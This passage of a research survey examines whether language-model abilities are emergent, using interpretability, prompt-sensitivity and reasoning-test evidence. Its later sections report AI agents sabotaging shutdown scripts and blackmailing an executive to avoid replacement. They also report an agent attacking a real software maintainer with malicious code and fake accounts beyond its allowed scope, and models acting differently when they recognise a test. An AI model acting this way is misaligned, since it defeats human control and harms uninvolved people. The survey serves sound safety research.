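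Another study, which Krakauer and colleagues cite, argued instead that the internal model was a large "bag of heuristics". In Othello, a new piece flips every line of opposing pieces that it traps against another piece of its own colour. A compact model would apply this one rule everywhere, while a bag of heuristics would have many narrow rules, each for certain squares after certain moves. Researchers might be able to read the correct board from either kind of network, so finding the board does not show that the network computes it in a simple way.

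The objection mainly concerns how the network builds the board. A board built by many narrow rules would still be a useful coarse-grained variable if the later layers predicted moves from it alone. Researchers can test this by editing the internal board, for example by changing one black piece to white, and checking whether the predicted moves fit the edited position. Krakauer and colleagues found the evidence from such edits weak.

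### From a circuit to a simple description

The same distinction applies to circuits in general. A researcher can use a list of 16 important heads to decide where to intervene, but the list is not yet the coarse-grained description that Krakauer and colleagues require, because predicting what those heads will do with a new text may still mean running the network.

Induction heads come closer to meeting the requirement. On a repeated random sequence, the rule "copy what followed last time" predicts the answer without any knowledge of the weights. In ordinary text, the model's output also depends on everything else it has learned. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier, the rule predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs", but other parts of the network may make a different name more likely, and the rule alone doesn't determine which name the model will predict. So there is a good case that induction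 heads are emergent in this stricter sense, but only within a narrow range of texts.

It is also unclear where a circuit ends. Baherwani and colleagues patched up to 16 heads, but the effect grew with the number patched, so 16 is an arbitrary cutoff. In the forum essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that uncertainty over what counts as a circuit is the main problem rather than a technical detail.

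Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that methods for explaining neural networks, including causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. The experiment that removed random heads as well as induction heads is a simple example of such a test.

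### Complete accounts of large models

Most of the evidence about circuits comes from small models or simple tasks. Olsson and colleagues based their case for large models partly on analogy, since they saw the same changes at every size they studied. But they warned that larger models have more heads, which leaves more room for other mechanisms that combine them. The 3-billion-parameter model that still beat chance without its induction heads is consistent with that warning, though one result on artificial sequences is weak evidence.

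Explanations of single answers from large models are already very complicated. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who found in 2025 that faithfully describing a model's mechanisms required an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in fairly simple cases. An explanation with that many parts might be accurate and still not be a simpler description.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks' mechanisms but now focuses more on safety research that could be useful within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems and the concern that models' written reasoning may reveal less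 of what they are doing. Both reasons would apply even if a full understanding were possible, so Anthropic's change of direction is little evidence about whether it is.

One alternative is to translate a model's activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description can indicate what information the network holds at some point, but not which components produced it, so it is more useful for monitoring a model than for explaining how an ability emerged.

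Other researchers think pessimism about mechanisms has gone too far. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that individual neurons in feed-forward layers are mostly understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Roughly 90% of the units he examined had one main job, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that neurons are predictable and easy to describe briefly.

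If this is right, large models are less opaque than the argument from complexity suggests. But a model of that size has more than a million neurons, and a clear label for every one would only describe the parts separately. To meet Krakauer and colleagues' requirement, an explanation would have to be shorter than that list of labels and predict how the parts work together.

### What partial accounts can do

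Researchers can often predict or control a behaviour without a complete account of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In one Llama model, for example, the same neuron helps produce the name "John" whether the text is about who wrote the fourth Gospel or about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The circuit for a fact can therefore be large and still be understandable.

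In the second part of the work, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to steer models' behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Such steering is limited evidence about emergence, because an intervention can work without revealing a circuit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction linked to awareness of being tested from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The direction clearly affected the behaviour, but the experiment did not show which components produce the behaviour or how training created it.

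Partial accounts are more informative when researchers compare them across versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap matched each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained in and hidden. They found that fine-tuning had reused functions that neurons already had from pretraining, so existing parts can produce a new behaviour. With their auditing methods, a researcher can find a hidden behaviour from the weights without knowing the prompt that triggers it. To learn how often the behaviour appears in use, the researcher still has to prompt the model and count the occurrences.

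## Test scores when the prompt is changed

Experiments that change only the prompt don't require access to a model's internals. Lu and colleagues ran many such experiments for *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), which attributes the claimed emergent abilities to in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge.

### Tasks with and without worked examples

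Lu and colleagues tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have also fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used prompts with and without worked examples. According to Berti and colleagues, the experiments covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Without examples, base models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mostly tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of linguistic form.

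Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning lets instructions trigger the same in-context learning that examples trigger in a base model. This would explain how tuned models can solve a range of tasks without examples. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) cites about 1,000 experiments by Lu's team, in which the tasks that base models solved with examples overlapped heavily with those that tuned models solved without them.

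A base model can fail a task when the prompt has no examples, for reasons that have little to do with ability. Bonial and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 3 70B two sums, 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, and it completed 8 + 3 with 12. These examples define the task, since nothing else in the prompt indicates that the model should add an extra one. Their other task is a puzzle about the order of five books on a shelf, which needs no examples to define it. But a base model continues text, and a puzzle isn't always followed by its solution, so the examples may mainly indicate that an answer should come next.

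Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested the link between examples in the prompt and instruction tuning more directly. They instruction-tuned 90 models, using versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They then compared each kind of tuned model, prompted without examples, to its base model, prompted with examples. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated across tasks. On six BIG-Bench tasks, tuning did not enable models to solve anything that their base models failed to solve with examples. Replacing the labels "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2" lowered the scores of both kinds of model.

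These results are consistent with a shared mechanism but don't establish one. A tuned model and its base model have the same pretraining, so they would probably score low on the same tasks even if they processed them in different ways. The evidence is stronger that instruction tuning on this scale added few new abilities.

The University of Bath's press release *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) went much further. It said that language models cannot acquire new skills without explicit instruction, are therefore controllable and safe, and are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". The forecast about reasoning has failed. Berti and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. The safety argument was also weak, because a user can instruct a model to do something harmful. Gurevych, who led the research, said more carefully that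 the results did not mean AI posed no threat at all.

### Whether in-context learning explains emergence away

Bonial and colleagues say that in-context learning improves with scale until it is strong enough for a given task. If so, dozens of seemingly separate unexpected abilities would all be results of in-context learning. In-context learning may still be emergent under the scale-based definition, since smaller models fail when given the same examples.

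The explanation also risks being circular. If the only evidence that in-context learning has become strong enough for a task is that the model can now do the task with examples, the explanation restates the result. Researchers would need to measure in-context learning separately and use that measure to predict which tasks each model can solve. If the measure rose smoothly and the predictions were right, the tasks would no longer count as emergent, because extrapolation would have worked. If the measure jumped unpredictably, in-context learning would be the emergent ability, and success on the tasks would follow from it.

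Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues that comes close to such a test. Elhady's team wrote puzzles with no natural language, such as picking the largest number in a list, which a model can solve only by working out the rule from examples. They then trained two copies of Llama 2 7B further, one on Basque alone and one on Basque with 20% English. Both copies eventually predicted Basque text about equally well. The Basque-only copy lost nearly all its ability to solve the puzzles within 2,000 steps, and its scores on Basque multiple-choice tests never rose much. The other copy kept over 94% of its puzzle performance, and its test scores jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

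This supports Lu's account, because the loss of in-context learning came before the gap in test scores. It also counts against Du and colleagues' view that models with equal loss have equal abilities. However, the Basque-only copy's weights moved much further from their starting point, which could have damaged other things. Both copies were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show why larger models learn better from context.

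### Wording, formatting and scoring

A model's scores can differ widely between two prompts that contain the same information. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts with worked examples. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy changed by as much as 76 points, more than GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition with scale. The best formats for one model were often not the best for another, so using the same format for every model size doesn't make a comparison fair.

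Larger models of that generation were also sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. It also describes tests of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

Newer evidence suggests that larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt, though still sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity decreased as models in the same series got larger, and that instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models. Going from no worked examples to one also reduced sensitivity substantially. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which covers 12,000 instructions with 11 variants each, reports that instructions with higher average scores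 had less variation in scores between variants. This may be partly arithmetic, because on a scale from 0 to 100, scores with a mean of $m$ cannot have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$, which is 50 when the mean is 50 but only about 22 when it is 95.

The scoring method may cause more of the variation in scores between prompts than the models do. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt. They first scored ARC-Challenge, a science exam, with a common automatic method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent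 across prompts, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, an automatic scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the model judge.

Average scores can stay stable even when results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to a sample of questions under all 12 prompts. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some prompts and wrong under others. On the very difficult GPQA Diamond exam, the figure was 48%. A benchmark average is therefore much more reliable than a claim based on one question and one prompt.

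Model judges also have prompts, and changing them can change the judgments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models chose between pairs of answers under two equivalent sets of instructions, and their usual preference changed on two or three of ten questions. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that changing the format of a judge's prompt shifted its agreement with the benchmark's labels by more than five points for one pair of models, but the effect was not consistent for another pair. Hua's judges had an easier task because they were given the correct answer, and judges from two companies gave almost identical scores.

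Some prompt changes put pressure on the model rather than alter the format, and larger models don't always handle these better. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that several medium-sized models were much less accurate when a user claimed authority, while some larger models did better than the medium-sized ones. A researcher who tested only small and medium-sized models could wrongly conclude that robustness falls with scale.

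### Asking a model to reason first

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, at first seemed to help only models with more than about 100 billion parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did without the technique.

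That threshold no longer holds. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) found that chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by 54 to 68 points on two sets of mathematics problems for models with only 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On a coding test, it raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score by 23 points and lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's by 29. So the size at which the prompt helps depends on the task and on how developers trained the model. The type of task matters for large models too. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) analysed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic.

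Measuring the gain from chain-of-thought requires a score without reasoning, which is hard to get. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the "direct answer" condition. When they asked 29 open models for only the final answer, 43% of the replies to mathematics problems were still long, and most of those they sampled contained reasoning. In a second condition, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after it had generated 16 more tokens.

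Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, $F$ its accuracy when forced to answer at once, and $w$ the share of long replies when it is merely asked for a direct answer. If long replies are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the accuracy of requested answers is

$$R = wC + (1-w)F$$

and the measured gain shrinks to

$$C - R = (1-w)(C-F)$$

Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. It gained 16.0 points over forced answers on a set of competition problems. It gave long replies to 79% of requests for a direct answer, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over requested answers, compared with an actual gain of 2.7.

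Whether chain-of-thought appears to help larger models more depends partly on the prompt it is compared with. Ariel and colleagues tested this claim in eight series of models. On competition mathematics, it held in seven series when they compared chain-of-thought with requested answers, but in only four when they compared it with forced answers. On the logic and language tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding counts were six and eight.

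Examples in the prompt cause a similar problem. Ariel and colleagues found that five examples with bare answers lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.7 points when they only asked the models for a direct answer, but raised it by 2.9 points when they forced the models to give one. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning, cutting the share of long replies from 44% to 4%. Anyone who repeats Lu's comparison on newer instruction-tuned models will have to separate the effect of what the examples teach from the effect of suppressed reasoning.

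### Theory of mind

The dispute over theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, shows how much test results can depend on small changes to a prompt. In the classic test, the false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look for it, one has to go by her outdated belief rather than the marble's actual location.

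Kosinski had a research assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, write 40 new tasks of this kind so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) describes early results like this as hinting at a latent theory of mind in language models.

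Ullman replied with small alterations that remove the false belief. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) describes a variant in which someone Sam trusts has said what is really inside, so the right answer becomes "popcorn". GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered versions.

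Unlike paraphrases, Ullman's changes should reverse the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions has probably matched the familiar story. But failing the altered version doesn't always mean that a model can't reason about beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2025 analysis in which many errors disappeared once the prompt spelled out what the change implied about the situation. If a bag is transparent, for instance, the prompt could add that Sam can see the popcorn. A model that succeeds only with this addition may be able to reason about beliefs but fail to work out what Sam can see.

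Later tests also gave mixed results. In a larger set of tests from 2024, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony. In 2025, Sclar and colleagues searched for combinations of events that would confuse models. GPT-4o got 9% of the resulting stories right and Llama-3.1-70B got none, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), which adds that adults sometimes fail altered versions too. These two models date from 2024, and scores on stories chosen because models fail them are weak evidence of average performance. By October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* reported that frontier models match people on many of these tests, but that simple changes still disrupt them.

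Sahin and colleagues looked inside two smaller models for the cause of correct answers. They compared three tasks in which something preserves an earlier state: stories about an outdated belief, stories about a photograph taken before an object moved, and Python code in which a list changes after the program has copied it. Using activation patching, they found that largely the same attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B detected the mismatch between the preserved and current states in all three. They also took the direction that separated outdated from current photographs and added it to those heads while the model read belief stories. This shifted the model's answers about as much as the direction from the belief stories did.

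A model that had only memorised Sally's story would probably not use the same heads for Python. But the mechanism is not specific to minds, so success on the task is weak evidence of a dedicated theory of mind. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether other parts of the network deal specifically with beliefs. The emergent behaviour may therefore be a general ability to keep track of outdated information, and a false-belief story is one of several prompts that bring it out.

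### Abilities that a prompt can hide

A prompted test can also make a model look less able than it is. A researcher can ask a model which of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is grammatical, or compute the probability the model gives each sentence and see which is higher. The second method only requires the model to predict text. To answer the question, the model also has to understand the request, compare the sentences and report its choice.

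In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that prompted judgments were generally worse than direct measurements of a model's probabilities. The two agreed less as the prompted question became less like predicting the next word.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares the probability a model gives to a sentence's final word when it sees only the start of the sentence with the probability it gives when a prompt asks for the word. As the title indicates, the prompt's added demands hide more of what small models can do than of what large models can do. If a small and a large model both know the grammar but only the large one can handle the question, grammar will appear to emerge with scale in a plot of prompted scores.

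Direct measurement isn't always possible, because many commercial services don't give researchers the probabilities. It also doesn't show whether a model will answer when asked, which matters to someone who wants a grammar checker. Scores based on probabilities can still depend on the prompt's format. The method that exaggerated prompt sensitivity in Hua's experiments used the probabilities of answer options after a prompted question, so the model still had to handle the format.

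Prompting can still provide useful evidence about a model, even though results are sensitive to the prompt. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting is a behavioural science and that researchers discovered few-shot learning and chain-of-thought through it. They look for behaviour that seemed unlikely beforehand but proves reliable afterwards. Careful prompting can also show the limits of an ability. In one case they describe, a model could decode messages in which every letter was shifted 1, 3 or 13 places along the alphabet, which are common shifts on the internet, but did much worse with other shifts.

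### Controls for prompt effects

These studies justify a fairly specific set of checks before anyone calls a score evidence of an emergent ability.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the instructions | Whether the result depends on particular words |
| Change the format and mark answers by meaning | Whether the model failed the task or only the layout |
| Remove the worked examples | Whether the model can do the task from the question alone |
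| Replace the examples with irrelevant text of the same length | Whether the content of the examples matters, or only the longer prompt |
| Make a small edit that reverses the right answer | Whether the model follows the facts or a familiar pattern |
| Use several prompts at every model size | Whether a jump comes from one prompt that suits only the larger models |

The irrelevant text controls for length, because adding examples also lengthens the prompt and moves the question further from the start. If irrelevant text raises the score as much as the examples do, the model probably did not learn the task from the examples. Swapping the labels in the examples is a stricter test. Bonial and colleagues cite experiments in which models read film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then applied the swapped labels to new reviews. A model that had only recognised a familiar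 task would have kept the usual meanings.

When researchers remove examples from a prompt, they should also record how often the model writes out its reasoning before answering, or require short answers both with and without the examples. For open models, they can also measure answer probabilities directly to find out whether small models have abilities that their answers don't show.

Researchers should use the same set of prompts at every model size and publish the spread of scores as well as the best one. Suppose a small model scores between 5% and 60% across 12 prompts, and a large one scores between 50% and 70%. One prompt might show a jump from 5% to 70%, while another shows a fall from 60% to 50%. The results from all 12 show that the small model already has much of the ability and that the larger one mainly depends less on the wording.

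## Agent behaviour when the instructions are reworded

Prompt controls also matter when researchers test what a model tends to do. An AI agent is a model that works on a computer over many steps, running commands and reading the results. If an agent disables the script that would switch it off, training may have given it a drive to survive, or the instructions it was following may have led it to do so. Researchers can reword the instructions to see whether the behaviour goes away.

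### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test of this kind and described it in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). A model worked through simple maths problems on a computer where it could run commands and edit files. Partway through, it saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

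Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown script in some runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction. The models had the same prompts, so the wording alone cannot explain why o3 resisted and Grok 3 did not. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that, for twelve of the models in Palisade's later work, most of the results may well be evidence against widespread resistance.

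Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its problems. Palisade responded by testing four clearer wordings, the strongest of which put shutdown above every other instruction. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's models still often disabled the shutdown script. Codex-mini did so in 47% of runs even when told to allow the shutdown with the task unfinished. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because Palisade had also made small changes to the setup that increased resistance. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt had the largest effect, and it made the models resist more. OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users', so the move should have made them resist less.

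Two further rewordings concerned the model's survival. Changing "yourself" to "the machine" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Warning the model that the computer held its only copy, and that it would never run again, increased resistance substantially in every model tested. Either a survival drive or imitation of stories about machines that fight for their lives could explain this increase. Palisade thought the models probably recognised the warning as fiction, and did not consider a survival drive a good explanation for most of the behaviour it observed.

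### Stating which instruction comes first

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, studied the same behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the notice.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
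|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown overrides all other instructions | 100% |
| Told this, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

This strict rule also counted submitting answers early or reading the shutdown script as a failure, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. When the model had been told to allow shutdown and still did something else, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In the last row, the model had nothing left to finish and made no attempt to stay on, which fits this explanation.

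The clearest instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini across 500 runs each. Zero cases in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might reappear in more runs or a modified environment. Their wording gave shutdown priority, but it also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands as a way of complying. The statement of priority therefore does not account for the whole rise from 84% to 100%.

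Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer wordings in their own environment to find out why those wordings had worked less well. The wordings were less effective there too. Instructions that seem equally clear to a person can evidently have quite different effects on a model.

### What it means if the behaviour disappears

The logic is a matter of comparing how well each explanation predicts the result:

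$$\frac{P(\text{drive} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{no drive} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{drive})}{P(\text{no drive})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{drive})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no drive})}$$

If one clarifying sentence removes the behaviour, that is good evidence against a drive that overrides instructions, but almost no evidence about a mild preference. With invented numbers, ambiguity alone might produce this result 95% of the time, a strong drive 5% of the time, and a weak drive that yields to clear instructions 90% of the time. The result would then reduce the odds of a strong drive, relative to ambiguity alone, by a factor of 19, but hardly change the odds of a weak one. Full compliance after the threat of replacement has the same limitation, because a mild preference would not show up if the instruction always outweighed it.

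Some commenters on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post disagreed that ambiguous instructions explained the models' behaviour. They thought the models recognise that shutdown would stop them from reaching a goal, but prioritise explicit instructions over that goal. A developer can forbid one unwanted action with an explicit instruction, but cannot list every other action that might help with some goal. A reply from the DeepMind side distinguished between avoiding shutdown because it interrupts the present task and a general tendency to self-preservation across tasks. The experiments are consistent with the narrower behaviour alone. The critics replied that the narrower behaviour is still dangerous, because nearly any task gives a model a reason to avoid interruption.

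The two explanations overlap on the question of emergence, because an ambiguous prompt leaves the model to choose, and its choice depends on its weights. The maths problems supplied the goal, but o3 was much more likely than Grok to keep pursuing it past an obstacle. A commenter on Palisade's post suggested that this tendency comes from training that rewards completed tasks, so the models behave as if someone were about to grade them. In a test of this idea, the prompt awarded points for finishing the task until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. With this prompt, warning the model that it would never run again caused no appreciable increase in resistance. The commenter had adjusted the prompt using two of the tested models, so the result needs repeating on others.

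A conflict between tasks is a weaker explanation for the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments. Most models still blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, even when they had no assigned goal and were told that the new model had the same priorities. But some distrusted that assurance, and Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

### Correcting the facts in a replayed incident

Researchers can also keep the task the same and change what they tell the model about the situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had reason to do this after a cybersecurity test in July 2026. AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations that had no part in the test. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).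 AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. If it attacked because of that mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, agents periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the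 internet was real. They then let the model continue from the edited summary, while a separate program made up the results of its commands.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it separately whether the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run, so ignorance of the facts is a poor explanation for the attacks. An explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction was in the summary, and might have worked better in a system prompt or a message from the user.

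Because the behaviour persisted after rewording, the wording is a weaker explanation, but the scenario may still be the cause. Every replay began when the model was about to attack, with its own earlier output in its context. The replays therefore measure how often the model continues an attack, whereas only about a fifth of its original runs involved any unsanctioned action. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 varied scenarios. GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver malicious code in these scenarios, although it had often continued the attack in the replays. This may not reflect greater restraint, because the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles.

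The same scenarios are also evidence that the weights matter. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. So Mythos 5 showed this tendency in many settings, which is better evidence of a stable disposition than any number of edits to one transcript.

That disposition may come from biased reasoning rather than a wish to do harm. When researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers use such assistants too. All the invalid reasons Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training that favours task completion biased the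 model's reasoning, which is similar to the explanation the commenter on Palisade's post proposed for shutdown. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the question they were asked. Six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

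### When the model recognises a test

Later Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models behaved better because they had better dispositions or because they were better at spotting tests.

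Models recognise tests from cues in the context, such as a moral dilemma or an artificial task. If such a cue changes the behaviour, that is a prompt effect, even when the instructions are clear. But the ability to detect the cue comes from the weights, so a more capable model could look better behaved than a weaker one only because it recognises more of the tests.

Test recognition can also make a model's behaviour look worse. Of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply immediately, 33% included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures when Gemini had been told to allow shutdown, but 89% of them included this speculation. The DeepMind team compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the puzzle is to get round this. Without the same figures for compliant runs, though,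 it isn't clear that the speculation caused the resistance.

In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 6% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested, and in more than half of those where it concluded that the situation was real. Because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions, something else might have affected both the conclusion and the behaviour. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that test awareness itself affects behaviour, because suppressing it made misaligned behaviour more common.

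GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's scenarios that its commands were returning fabricated results, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real targets. AISI left the model out of the replay for this reason. But Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people, so researchers can't dismiss bad behaviour just because a model claims to be in a simulation.

It is hard to measure how often models recognise tests. Researchers compared several methods on 976 transcripts, half from published tests and half from real use. When asked directly, most models classified the majority of both kinds as tests, but they almost never mentioned being tested in their written reasoning. Similarly, Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility during the task, but when researchers asked afterwards about the task's purpose, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers.

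### Rephrasing alignment tests in bulk

In a five-day project in 2026, participants in a training programme for AI safety researchers rewrote prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 26 ways, from typos to changes of tone, and gave them to 14 models. They expected more capable models to be less sensitive to the wording, and deeper changes to matter more than superficial ones. The results were too inconsistent to support either prediction.

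Presenting a situation as hypothetical made answers more sycophantic, and this was the clearest pattern. More capable models were less affected, but this trend depended largely on a few weak Llama models. On the sycophancy test, nearly every model's score varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. AISI's April 2026 summary of *Ask Don't Tell* also reported that the phrasing of a user's input affects sycophancy. The evidence was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

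Much of the inconsistency probably comes from the small number of runs. The project used only two or three original prompts per test and ran each variation four times. If a model is dishonest half the time, an estimate from four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 400 runs of each wording.

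## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Rewording a prompt shows how much a behaviour depends on the context. Researchers can also change the weights and keep the test questions the same. The best-known experiment of this kind came from Betley and colleagues in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

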